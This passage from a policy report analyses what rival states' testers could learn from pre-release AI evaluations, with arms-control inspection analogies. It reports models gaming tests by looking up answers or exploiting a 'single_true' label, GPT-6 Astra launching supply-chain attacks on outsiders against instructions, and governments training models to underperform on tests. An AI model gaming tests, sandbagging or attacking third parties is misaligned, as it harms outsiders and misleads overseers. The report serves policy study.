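Supervising testers on its own premises gives the host more control. Charnock and colleagues list measures from other industries, such as screening visitors, escorting them, giving them temporary accounts and letting them read documents only in a special room. The host can then stop testers from taking records home, which would make distillation very difficult, though testers can still remember what they saw. The developer has to assign staff to supervise them, and the testers may have to do without some of their own tools. If they have only a week with the model,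 they could spend much of it setting up in an unfamiliar place.

Confidentiality agreements cost less but depend on enforcement. An American developer can sue an American evaluator that breaks one, but would have little chance of proving in court that a Chinese institute had briefed its own intelligence service. The institute might still keep its promises to be invited again, though that incentive weakens as the secret becomes more valuable.

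Secure computing could in theory protect both the host's model and the tester's tests. One approach uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner cannot read. The host puts in the model, the tester puts in the tests, and only the agreed results come out. *From Models to Services* reports that enclaves on recent Nvidia chips slow most queries by less than 7%, so speed is not the main obstacle. But Bucknall and colleagues describe an early trial in which evaluators could run only fixed sets of questions, and the set-up revealed the model's architecture to them. Researchers have also found ways to extract secrets from enclaves. And a Chinese institute testing an American model would have to trust an American chip maker to hide its tests from the developer.

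Cryptography avoids the need to trust the chip maker, but it is far too slow. With one method, a model with 7 billion parameters took about five minutes to produce each token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about three and a half days, and frontier models are much larger.

Both approaches work best when the tester receives only a score. But a careful tester also wants the record of what the model did, and the enclave protects less as the host releases more of that record.

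Bucknall and colleagues also suggest a neutral intermediary that sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but both sides would have to trust the intermediary with an unreleased model and secret tests, and it is hard to think of one that both Washington and Beijing would accept.

### What the host learns from the tester

Outside evaluators usually test a model on the developer's own servers, so the developer can see every question. Some developers promise certain customers that they won't keep records, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. The creators of ARC-AGI, a test made of abstract puzzles, were worried enough that they tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set and kept the fully private set off the company's servers.

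The developer might train on the questions, deliberately or by accident, so that the next model scores well without being any better. It might also learn what the tester measures and improve only that. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and ran their emission controls differently at other times. An AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place, so it wouldn't need to detect one.

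Secrecy also makes some tests worse. METR's predecessor audited an Anthropic model without explaining its methods in detail. Anthropic's staff later said they could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about those methods.

A rival's test questions also give the developer intelligence about the rival. Suppose Chinese testers ask an American model to break into a copy of a control system for power stations. The developer learns that the testers worry about that system, and perhaps that Chinese power stations use it. If they ask about a flaw that nobody has published, the developer learns that China knows about it. A precise question shows how much its author knows, even if the testers withhold the correct answer. They could hide their real interests among irrelevant questions, but those would use up their quota.

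Where a test is run matters most when the test draws on classified knowledge, such as knowledge of nuclear weapons or of a state's own hacking methods. American officials can give such tests to an American developer in a classified setting, as CAISI's agreements allow. Washington and Beijing have no such setting that they both trust. If a Chinese institute typed a classified question into an American company's server, it would in effect be giving the question to the American government. Its testers would probably withhold their best tests and use harmless substitutes, so Beijing would learn less about how dangerous the model was to China.

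## Which kinds of knowledge lose value when shared early

A Chinese institute would want to keep its best test questions off an American server, because a test is no longer reliable once the developer has seen it. But the developer usually loses nothing if the public learns its model's score, and it often publishes the score itself.

A test score and a private test question both lose value when shared early, but different people bear the loss. The score gives a rival an advantage only until everyone has it. A private question has to stay secret to be of any use, so disclosure makes it useless to whoever wrote it.

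If a host regrets showing a score to a rival's testers, it can end their head start by publishing the score the same day. But publishing a private test question after a leak only makes things worse, because every other developer can then train on it too.

An undisclosed software flaw can lose value in both ways. Suppose the NSA reads the email of another country's foreign ministry through a flaw in the ministry's server software. If that country's testers find the flaw while evaluating a model, the ministry can fix its server, and the NSA loses access. The country's spies can also use the flaw against other people's servers, but only until the software's maker learns of it and everyone installs the fix.

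### When states hide what they can do

Armed forces have long had to choose which secrets to give away. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) examined "clandestine capabilities", military assets that depend on secrecy to work. For example, a navy might be able to follow a rival's submarines by the sound of one noisy pump. If it reveals this, the rival may act more cautiously in a crisis, but its engineers will replace the pump. If the navy says nothing, it can keep following the submarines, but the ability can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it.

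Green and Long argue that states in a long peacetime competition sometimes have reason to reveal secret capabilities, though most earlier scholars thought they had little. A state is more likely to reveal a capability that it can duplicate or that the adversary probably couldn't counter. For example, a navy loses less by revealing one way of tracking submarines if it has a second.

Anthropic made a similar choice when it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. It said publicly that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, an ability nobody can counter just by hearing about it. But it kept nearly all the individual flaws secret, because an attacker could use each one until it was fixed.

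Anthropic also published short codes computed from its unpublished reports of flaws, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Nobody can work out a report from its code, but once Anthropic releases the report, anyone can recompute the code and check that Anthropic had already written it in April. Until then, readers have to take the company's word that the report describes a real flaw.

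A host might even want a rival to see some results. Mahnken points out in *Selective Disclosure* that hiding a new weapon delays an adversary's response, while revealing part of it can provoke the adversary into spending money on defences against a weapon it only half understands. A rival's testers would therefore have to wonder whether the host had deliberately let them see an impressive result.

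### Eight kinds of knowledge

In the table below, "shelf life" means how long the knowledge stays useful to a rival that learns it early. "Ease of countering" means how easily the host, or anyone else who stands to lose, can undo the rival's gain. The entries are rough judgements.

| Knowledge | Shelf life | Ease of countering | Would a tester normally see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability levels | Weeks for an ordinary release, months or more for a restricted or cancelled one | Easy: publish the result | Yes |
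| Release timing | Until launch | Easy: change the date | Roughly |
| Weaknesses in safeguards | Until the developer finds out | Easy once known, impossible before | Yes, finding them is part of the job |
| Private test questions | Until the author replaces them or models solve them all | Hard: someone has to write a new test | Its own, but the host's only in an exchange |
| Unpatched software flaws | Days to years | Hard: someone has to find, fix and install | Yes, if the test uses real software |
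| Architecture | Until designs change | Hard, but the harm is small | Little without white-box access |
| Training methods | Months to years | Nearly impossible | Only from documents or staff |
| Weights | Until free models are as good | Nearly impossible | No, though a white-box tester can study them |

### Scores and launch dates

AISI's hardest hacking test shows how a capability score becomes outdated. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts.

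AISI published this result on 1 December 2026, two weeks after the model went on sale, but it had tested a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. A rival's tester in AISI's position would therefore have known the result at least two weeks before the public did. Customers couldn't have discovered it themselves in the meantime, because OpenAI sells the model with tighter cybersecurity safeguards. Once AISI published the score, knowing it no longer gave anyone an advantage.

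The tester would still know better than the public what the score meant. The simulated network had no security staff watching it, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Those facts make the result less alarming, but AISI thinks the models can probably do more than it measured. AISI disclosed all this, but a less open tester could have published the score and shared the caveats only with its own government.

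Launch dates matter less. If a rival state learned one, its developers could bring their own launches forward, and its network defenders would know how long they had to prepare. Testers usually know the rough date because they have to finish before it, but plans change. A tester who reported in early September that GPT-6.1 Astra would come out in October would have been wrong, because OpenAI shelved it.

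### Weaknesses in safeguards

A jailbreak loses most of its value once the developer knows about it. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI checks new models against jailbreaks that people found in earlier rounds. It can't check against jailbreaks it hasn't heard of.

Weaknesses have become harder to find. In December 2025 the British government reported that the time AISI's specialists needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. A tester who has the model for a week still has much more time than that, and every system AISI had tested could be bypassed in some way, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

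The host can reduce this danger by letting several independent groups attack the same model. A rival's testers could keep quiet about a weakness, but they wouldn't know whether AISI had found the same one and reported it. They might plan an operation around the weakness and find on launch day that the developer had fixed it.

### Software flaws before AI

The developer of the AI model often has nothing at stake when knowledge of a software flaw is shared early. The people harmed are those who run the flawed software, and they may never have heard of the evaluation.

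The best historical evidence on how long such flaws stay secret is *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research institute. They examined a private collection of programs that exploit "zero-days", which are flaws the software's maker doesn't know about. On average, 6.9 years passed between the private discovery of a flaw and its public disclosure. About a quarter of the exploits lasted less than 18 months and another quarter lasted a decade or longer, The Intercept (2017) reported, and severe flaws were no more likely to disappear quickly than minor ones.

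Ablon and Bogart also estimated that outsiders independently find about 5.7% of the flaws in a given collection within a year. At a steady rate, that is about 0.4% in four weeks, so a tester who found 200 flaws four weeks before a model's launch could expect outsiders to find about one of them by launch day.

These numbers are open to doubt because the collection was small and may have been unusual, and because the study measured how often flaws became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* explains that a rival's spies might find a flaw and tell nobody. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports that an executive at Exodus, a company that has supplied zero-days to police, thought the average life was closer to one year and the maximum about three. Even on his figures, most flaws would outlast the few weeks between an evaluation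 and an ordinary release.

### What Mythos Preview found

The RAND figures come from a time when searching for serious flaws required scarce human experts. In 2026 Anthropic's staff gave most of the search to the AI model Mythos Preview. They put a program and its source code in a sealed environment and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model then read the code, experimented and wrote a report. Staff ran many copies at once, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and interesting.

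A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The worst was a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video library, cost about $10,000 and turned up several important flaws, including a 16-year-old one.

When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, maintainers had fully patched less than 1% of the vulnerabilities it had found. This was partly because Anthropic has people check the most severe reports before sending them on, to avoid swamping volunteer programmers with false alarms.

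But those checks cover only part of the list. Carlini and colleagues write that human reviewers had examined 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. The company's claim of thousands more serious flaws assumes that the remaining reports are equally reliable. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* also points out that nobody has independently repeated Anthropic's best-known test of how well the model exploits flaws, which was run without some of the browser's usual protections.

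Some software flaws are hard to exploit even after they're found, so a rival could use only some of the flaws it found. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers, Mythos Preview had found many flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely. It couldn't turn any of them into a working remote attack because the kernel has several layers of defence. The FFmpeg flaw would also be hard to exploit.

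### What an evaluation-sized budget could find

Evaluations are cheap enough that a tester could hide a useful search inside one. AISI says it gave Mythos Preview ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each on its 32-step network attack. The Decoder reported that a run of that length cost about $85 with Anthropic's older Opus models. On Zero Energy, a typical run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, so a dozen runs would cost about $2,000 and $5,100 respectively.

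The OpenBSD search gives a rate to compare these with. If "several dozen" findings means about 40, each one cost about $500 and took 25 runs. At that rate, a tester could expect about four findings from 100 runs costing $2,000, and about ten if it spent $5,000 on a similar search.

The worst flaws are rarer. If one run in a thousand finds a flaw as serious as the 27-year-old one, the chance that at least one of *n* runs finds it is

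1 − 0.999ⁿ

This gives about 10% for 100 runs and 63% for 1,000, which is roughly the number of attempts in METR's usual test. A tester with a small budget might do somewhat better, because the search starts with the most promising files, but might do worse on software that others have already searched with the same model.

Testers can also find real software flaws by accident. In one of OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra was supposed to exploit recently published flaws, but it also found and used two previously unknown ones. OpenAI said it was reporting both to the software's maintainers. A rival state's institute running the same test could have kept them secret.

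Some tests are designed to find real flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes one that gives the model a goal to achieve against current commercial software and hardware with no planted vulnerability. Astra succeeded in 63% of the easy tasks, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A success may well mean the model has found an attack that works outside the laboratory.

A host that invited a rival could insist on testing with invented software that has planted flaws, which would make the list of flaws worthless to the rival. But the host would then learn less about what the model could do to a real system. The Zero Energy test had no planted route into the network, and AISI saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools to get in, behaviour that no earlier test of its kind had brought out. The records of those runs contain techniques that could work on other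 networks.

### How long a list of flaws would last

Defenders now have the same tools, so they should be able to find and fix flaws sooner. In the first month after the launch, about 50 organisations used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in important software, according to The Decoder. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older model. Anthropic says patched software is now reaching users much faster.

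If a rival's tester had searched Firefox with the model in March, Mozilla would probably have found and fixed some of the same flaws within weeks, because a model tends to find the same flaws whoever runs it. Anthropic gave each copy of the model a different file partly to avoid finding one bug hundreds of times. RAND's 5.7% rediscovery rate is therefore probably far too low for software whose makers have the model, though nobody seems to have published a modern figure.

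But an attacker needs only one flaw that lasts. Suppose each finding has a 5% chance of surviving until the attacker wants to use it. If the findings survive or disappear independently, the chance that at least one of *n* survives is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

| Budget | Findings | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 4 | 19% |
| $5,000 | 10 | 40% |
| $20,000 | 40 | 87% |

Even if a company finds and fixes 95% of its flaws, which is a very good rate, a tester with 40 findings would probably still have at least one left. In practice, companies don't fix each flaw independently. They may remove ten at once by rewriting a whole component, or none if they have gone out of business. A rival would do best to search neglected software, such as old industrial control systems.

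A flaw also remains dangerous for a while after a patch is released, because the patch shows attackers where the flaw was and many organisations take weeks to install it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws. The model chose 40 that looked usable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. Once a model can do this quickly, slow patching becomes much riskier. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations in December to patch within hours rather than days.

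The NCSC also expects open-weight models to match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability during 2027, according to Help Net Security. Anyone could then repeat a search for flaws that only testers and approved customers could make in 2026. A tester's list of flaws would no longer be exclusive, but defenders would have to find and fix the flaws before the new attackers used them.

If the test runs on the developer's machines, the developer can limit the rival's advantage by reading the same records as the tester and reporting any real flaws to the software's maker. The testing agreement would have to allow this, and someone would have to check the findings. In April, Anthropic was already finding flaws faster than people could check them, so a busy developer might check the rival's findings too late.

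### What AISI saw in GPT-6 Astra

AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much a tester's access to a model can differ from a customer's. OpenAI sells the model with filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work, but AISI tested it before release with these filters off. The institute says it can switch off such filters because it is a trusted partner, and that its test conditions are "not reflective of how frontier models are made available to the general public".

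In one test, AISI examined whether GPT-6 Astra would attack outsiders to complete a difficult hacking exercise. The exercise took place in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake, and other language models generated the outside world's responses. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people install, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

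OpenAI reports a lower figure for this evaluation, 60 cases of such behaviour in 499 runs (12%). The two figures probably differ because of different test versions or ways of counting. When AISI stated more clearly that the internet was off limits, the number fell to 2 in 500.

The testers could also read the model's reasoning. The model often asked for permission before attacking, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automatic reply, even when it had recognised the reply as automatic. It often considered whether the environment was a simulation. If it attacked only because it had correctly guessed that the environment was simulated, the results are weaker evidence of what it would do in a real one.

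A rival that had these results in August would have learned that the model might attack third parties without being asked. That would help a government decide whether to let its own agencies use the model. The advantage mostly ended in September, when OpenAI and AISI published the main findings.

Publication probably did more good than harm here. AISI had designed the test around earlier incidents in which models attacked real software projects, and it says information about past incidents is valuable for judging new models. Each institute that learns how a model misbehaved can look for the same behaviour in other models. A host therefore has less reason to hide this kind of finding from a rival than a list of flaws, though it might still want to remove details that would help someone provoke an attack.

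### Architecture, training methods and weights

A model's architecture is the least worrying design secret, because a tester can infer little of value about it from outputs and the developer may change it in the next model.

Training methods stay useful to a rival longer because it can use them on one model after another. The host can't take them back, and the rival doesn't have to publish anything that would show it was using them. The host's main protection is to keep its training documents from testers.

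AI agents may make even a short description of a method more useful. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested how well models could rebuild biological AI tools from published papers. A reduced-safeguard version of GPT-6 Astra reached 83% of the original tools' performance, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 69%. A frontier language model is presumably much harder to rebuild, and it needs far more chips. Still, a rival might now get further with a few pages of notes than it would have a year earlier.

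A thief can use model weights at once, without understanding how the developer produced them. The developer then loses exclusive use of the weights and control over who uses the model and for what. It can still run its own copy, so disclosure doesn't ruin weights the way it ruins a test question.

That loss matters less as free models catch up. Anyone who stole Claude Opus 4.6 at launch would have had about four months before the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched it on AISI's short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 also cost less to run, at $46 for a long test run compared with $85 for Opus. If the NCSC is right about 2027, a copy of GPT-6 Astra stolen in September 2026 might stay valuable for somewhat longer.

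### Private test questions

A test measures ability only if the model hasn't seen the answers. Suppose a model can really solve a share *p* of a test's questions, and its developer has trained it on a share *f* of them so that it gets those right. Its score is then

*f* + (1 − *f*)*p*

A model that can solve 30% of a test's questions without training on them will score 65% if its developer has trained it on half of them. Someone who sees only the score can't tell it apart from a model that can solve 65% without that training.

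If the tester knows which questions have leaked, it can drop them, but the result becomes less certain. For a true success rate of 30%, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points with 100 questions and 6.5 with 50. If the tester doesn't know which ones have leaked, it has to throw the test away or trust the developer.

A public test can lose value without any dishonesty. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages. OpenAI thinks the score may be too high because the model's training data probably included some of those flaws. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded with a different published flaw that it remembered. OpenAI built a second version of the test using only flaws that became public after the model's training data ended.

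Models that can use the internet may be able to look up a test's answers without having trained on them. The Decoder reported that searching online for solutions was one of the common ways models cheated on AISI's cybersecurity tests.

Good private questions take a lot of work to write. For one of OpenAI's biology tests, scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 laboratory procedures they had used. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several steps so that a model couldn't recall it. They then wrote three questions about each procedure. For other tests, OpenAI used outside researchers' unpublished experimental results, which are no longer private once the researchers publish them.

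Small oversights can also spoil a test. OpenAI retired one in which the model had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many were correct. Some versions of the model inferred that only one was correct from the label of a setting in the test software, which contained "single_true".

The test environment can also reveal information about the tester. In 2026 AISI put an AI agent in a sealed environment on its research platform to see what the agent could find out. AISI reported that the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators, and reconstructed part of the institute's recent work. A developer who could read the records of such a run would learn the same things.

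Suppose the United States and China exchanged tests. If CAISI gave its private problems to a Chinese institute, it could still use them to test American models, provided that the problems didn't spread further. But it could no longer trust the results for Chinese models, because DeepSeek or Moonshot might have trained on the problems. CAISI relied partly on private problems to estimate DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag, and if it gave them away, it would lose one of its best ways to check developers' own claims.

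Chinese developers could also use the American test questions to make their models look weaker. A government that wanted to hide how good its models were at hacking could have them trained to fail those questions while keeping the ability. An American tester who saw a low score would then have to consider whether the model had been trained to fail.

In an exchange of test questions, China would run the same risks with its own, but the side with the better test would give up more and would need months to replace it. Both sides would therefore be tempted to offer old tests. OpenAI has retired some of its cybersecurity tests because recent models do so well on them that their scores are too similar to be useful for comparison. It would lose nothing by sharing those tests, but the other side would learn little about its own best models from them.

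The two governments could instead exchange instructions for writing tests. For example, AISI could explain how it designed Zero Energy, and a Chinese institute could build its own network with different passwords, machines and weaknesses. Models might still get better at this kind of task if developers practised on similar networks, but neither side would have to reveal the test it was using to measure the other's models.

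## What theory and earlier inspections between rivals show

Long before anyone tested AI models, rival states had to decide how much to show each other's inspectors, and they mostly chose to show very little. Political scientists have tried to explain why, and several inspection schemes have run long enough to leave some record of what the inspectors learned.

### Why inspections can prevent a deal

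In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom agree to limit their arms because inspectors checking for cheating would also see other things, such as how to attack the base they were inspecting. An agreement could save both states money while keeping the same balance of power. The usual explanation for why they seldom reach one is that each fears the other will cheat in secret, but that doesn't explain why they refuse inspections that could prove they aren't cheating.

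Their model has one state that might arm and another that might monitor it. Under a deal, the first state doesn't arm, and the second makes concessions in return. The first state will keep the deal only if cheating doesn't pay, which requires

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects the attempt. *G* is how much better off the cheater is with the new weapons than under punishment, and *k* is what the attempt costs. *S* is the most that the other state can offer for good behaviour, and δ is how much a state values the next period compared with this one. The left side is the cheater's expected loss. The cheater loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because everyone then notices the weapons, or if the attempt fails and the other state detects it.

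Suppose δ is very close to 1, λ is 0.2, *G* is 40, *k* is 2 and *S* is 10. The right side is then 6 and the left side is 10 × (0.2 + 0.8τ), so τ must be at least 0.5, which means the monitoring state needs at least an even chance of catching each attempt.

States can sometimes check that a rival is keeping to an arms limit without inspections. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships this way, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies could see it. They reached no agreement on aircraft, since a factory that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers.

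Where spying isn't enough, the arming state has to admit inspectors, but the inspections must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better by breaking the deal and using what it had learned. This sets a maximum for τ. In the example, a deal needs inspections that catch at least 50% of attempts. If the maximum is 40%, no deal is possible. If it is 70%, any level of inspection between 50% and 70% will work.

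Negotiators can sometimes get rivals to accept more inspection by limiting what it reveals. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that American and Soviet inspectors could visit any missile site at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept its own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have seen American stealth technology. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles gave inspectors continuous access to only one production plant on each side. At the Soviet plant, the Americans used a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of the permitted ones.

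A state may oppose inspections to hide a weakness. In the early 1930s British ministers opposed them partly because inspectors would have seen how small Britain's stocks of war material had become. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. An AI developer with poor safeguards has a similar reason to keep testers out, even if its model contains nothing worth stealing.

### How well the model fits AI testing

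The theory would apply well if Washington and Beijing agreed to limit what their models could do. If they agreed not to build any model that could break into a power grid, each side would have to check by testing versions of the other's models with reduced safeguards. The same models would also be able to write software and find flaws in other programs, so testing them would reveal how good their developers were in other areas.

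*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) separates two features of a technology that affect inspections. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces, which determines what else they will see. Military and civilian uses of AI models are hard to tell apart, because the skills that let a model repair a company's network also help it break into one. AI models are also deeply integrated into both the economy and the armed forces.

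But today's pre-release evaluations enforce no limit on what models can do. The host isn't trying to reassure a rival, so there is no minimum level of access it has to provide. It gets a second opinion on its model, which testers at home can usually provide. An American developer therefore has little reason to accept even a small risk from Chinese testers unless they can find something other testers can't, or unless the Chinese government offers something in return.

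Released models are more like battleships, in that a rival can study many of them without the developer's help. A deal that covered only released models might not need much cooperation, but it would come too late to prevent a dangerous release.

### How knowledge of a rival affects a race

Coe and Vaynman focus on what a state might do to the rival it has inspected. What the state learns could also change how carefully it develops its own AI. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed ability and chooses how much safety to apply. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

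Take two teams whose abilities are random numbers between 0 and 2 and whose safety can range from 0 to 1. Suppose each thinks that a victory for the other would be as bad as a disaster. The model then gives these results:

| What the teams know | Winner's safety | Average risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's ability | 1 | 0% |
| Only their own ability | Half its own ability | 33% |
| Both teams' abilities | Its lead over the other team, up to 1 | 42% |

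In the second row, a team with an ability of 1.6 chooses a safety level of 0.8. Cutting safety further would win it more races but make each win more dangerous, and the two effects balance at 0.8. In the third row, the weaker team can drop its safety to zero, so the stronger team loses if its safety level exceeds its lead in ability.

The average combines very different results for close and uneven races. The team with an ability of 1.6 cuts its safety from 0.8 to 0.1 if it learns that its rival has an ability of 1.5, but raises it to 1 if it learns that its rival has only 0.4. In this example, learning the rival's ability makes the leader less careful when the rival has more than half the leader's ability, and more careful when the rival has less.

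Emery-Xu, Park and Trager examined the same two effects in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, a small lead improves a team's chances but does not guarantee victory. They found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead matters more. The relief of learning that a rival is far behind can then outweigh the alarm of learning that it is close, so the three researchers are less pessimistic about information than Armstrong and colleagues.

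It is hard to say which case the United States and China are in. Published estimates put Chinese AI models a few months behind, but that may be a large gap if the leader is improving quickly. The theoretical models also leave out much of what makes testing worrying. In them, a team can't use what it learns to raise its ability, so copying is impossible. The two teams also always know equally much about each other, whereas Chinese testers at an American company would inform only China.

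### The inspectors in Iraq

The best-documented misuse of an inspection scheme took place in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations set up a commission, UNSCOM, to make sure Iraq gave up its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Saddam Hussein's government feared that the United States would use the inspections to overthrow it.

That fear was reasonable. The CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup, according to research by Gregory Koblentz that Coe and Vaynman cite. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported, from American officials and documents, that US intelligence had rigged the commission's equipment without the commission's knowledge to intercept Iraqi military communications, most of which had nothing to do with banned weapons.

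The inspectors also had legitimate reasons to visit places an attacker would want to know about. Iraq's Special Security Office both hid the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam, who lived in palaces big enough to conceal a laboratory. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. The following month William Arkin, a military analyst, wrote in the Washington Post that about half the targets belonged to the regime's own apparatus, such as palaces and security forces. He also wrote that American planners had benefited from intelligence gathered through UNSCOM.

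It isn't clear how much this information contributed, because the United States also had satellites, defectors and its own spies. The attempts to overthrow Saddam in the 1990s all failed. But the case leaves little doubt that an intelligence service will use an inspection for other purposes if it has a strong enough reason.

The inspections also misled the Americans. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing visits to the most sensitive sites. Senior American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons, although some intelligence analysts suggested that Saddam might be worried about his own security. If an American developer turned away Chinese testers to protect its trade secrets, Beijing could make the same mistake and conclude that the developer was hiding a weapon.

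Many of UNSCOM's inspectors were on loan from governments. Its successor, set up in December 1999, employed its inspectors as United Nations staff. Under a similar rule for AI, an international body would inspect each side's laboratories in place of the other side's own institute. This would make infiltration harder, though a government could still recruit one of the body's employees.

### Open Skies

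The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, let its members photograph each other's territory from unarmed aircraft. The host country inspected the plane beforehand and sent its own people on the flight. The photographs could not show details smaller than about 30 centimetres, and any other member could buy copies.

By 2016 some senior American officers thought Russia was getting too much intelligence from its flights under the Open Skies Treaty. Admiral Cecil Haney, who commanded American nuclear forces, wrote to a congressman that the treaty had become a critical part of Russia's intelligence collection against the United States. Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told a House committee that Russia was gathering valuable information about bases, ports and other infrastructure. He was particularly worried about new digital cameras and what Russian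 analysts could do with the images.

The treaty's defenders replied that Russia could see much the same things from space. WorldView-3, an American satellite launched in 2014, took pictures with a resolution of 31 centimetres, and its owner sold them commercially. Russia also had its own spy satellites. The flights therefore gave Russia little head start over the public, which could learn most of what they showed at about the same time.

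This reply was strong but incomplete. An aircraft can fly below the clouds and take routes that satellites don't. The officers may also have had classified examples that they couldn't discuss. In public, though, they described what Russia could collect and gave no example of Russia learning something important from a flight photograph that satellites had missed.

The United States left the treaty in November 2020. It cited Russian restrictions on flights over places such as Kaliningrad and accused Russia of using the images to choose targets. Russia left the following year. Some of America's allies lost more than the United States did, because they had few or no satellites and had relied on the flights.

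The dispute resembles the one over released AI models. Beijing would gain little from a Chinese institute's report on a model that anyone could buy, just as it would gain little from an aerial photograph of a port when commercial images of that port were already on sale. A restricted model would be more like a port that no satellite could see, so a report on it could give Beijing information that it couldn't buy.

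### Chemical plants

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, international inspectors have to visit private companies' pesticide, plastics and medicine plants, because many ordinary factories could make ingredients for chemical weapons. Companies feared that an inspector might learn a valuable production process and pass it to a competitor or a foreign government.

The negotiators dealt with this by letting the host hide things. During a challenge inspection, which a member can demand at short notice if it suspects another of cheating, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also insist that inspectors choose at random which buildings to enter. If it refuses access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show another way that it is complying.

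Hosts can also restrict what the inspectors' instruments reveal. Inspectors can analyse a sample with software that compares it with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty and reports only the matches, so a profitable new compound invented by a company would not appear in the results. The American sensor at the Soviet missile plant worked on the same principle, and an AI developer could do something similar by releasing only a test's final score.

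The routine industry inspections seem to have worked reasonably well. Before the pandemic the inspectorate visited about 240 industrial sites a year, and no well-documented case has emerged of an inspector giving a company's secrets to a competitor. This is limited evidence, because a company might not notice a theft or might prefer not to disclose it. The more intrusive scheme, challenge inspections, has hardly any record, because no member demanded one in the treaty's first 25 years.

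A restricted instrument also misses whatever its designers left out. The Novichok nerve agents, one of which poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, were not on the treaty's lists until 2020. Before then, an instrument that recognised only listed chemicals would not have detected them. Fixed tests of a new AI model would similarly miss dangerous behaviour that nobody thought to test for.

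An inspectorate that holds other people's secrets also becomes a target for spies. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers with a car full of hacking equipment parked next to the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. They were probably after its work on chemical attacks and had no obvious interest in its information about factories. A neutral body that tested both American and Chinese models would have to expect similar attempts from both countries and others.

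### ArcSight

The closest case outside AI involves software. In October 2017 Reuters reported that Hewlett Packard Enterprise, an American technology company, had let a Russian testing company examine the source code of ArcSight, a program that warns an organisation's security staff of possible attacks on its computers. The Pentagon used ArcSight widely. Source code is the human-readable instructions that programmers write, and customers normally receive a working program without it.

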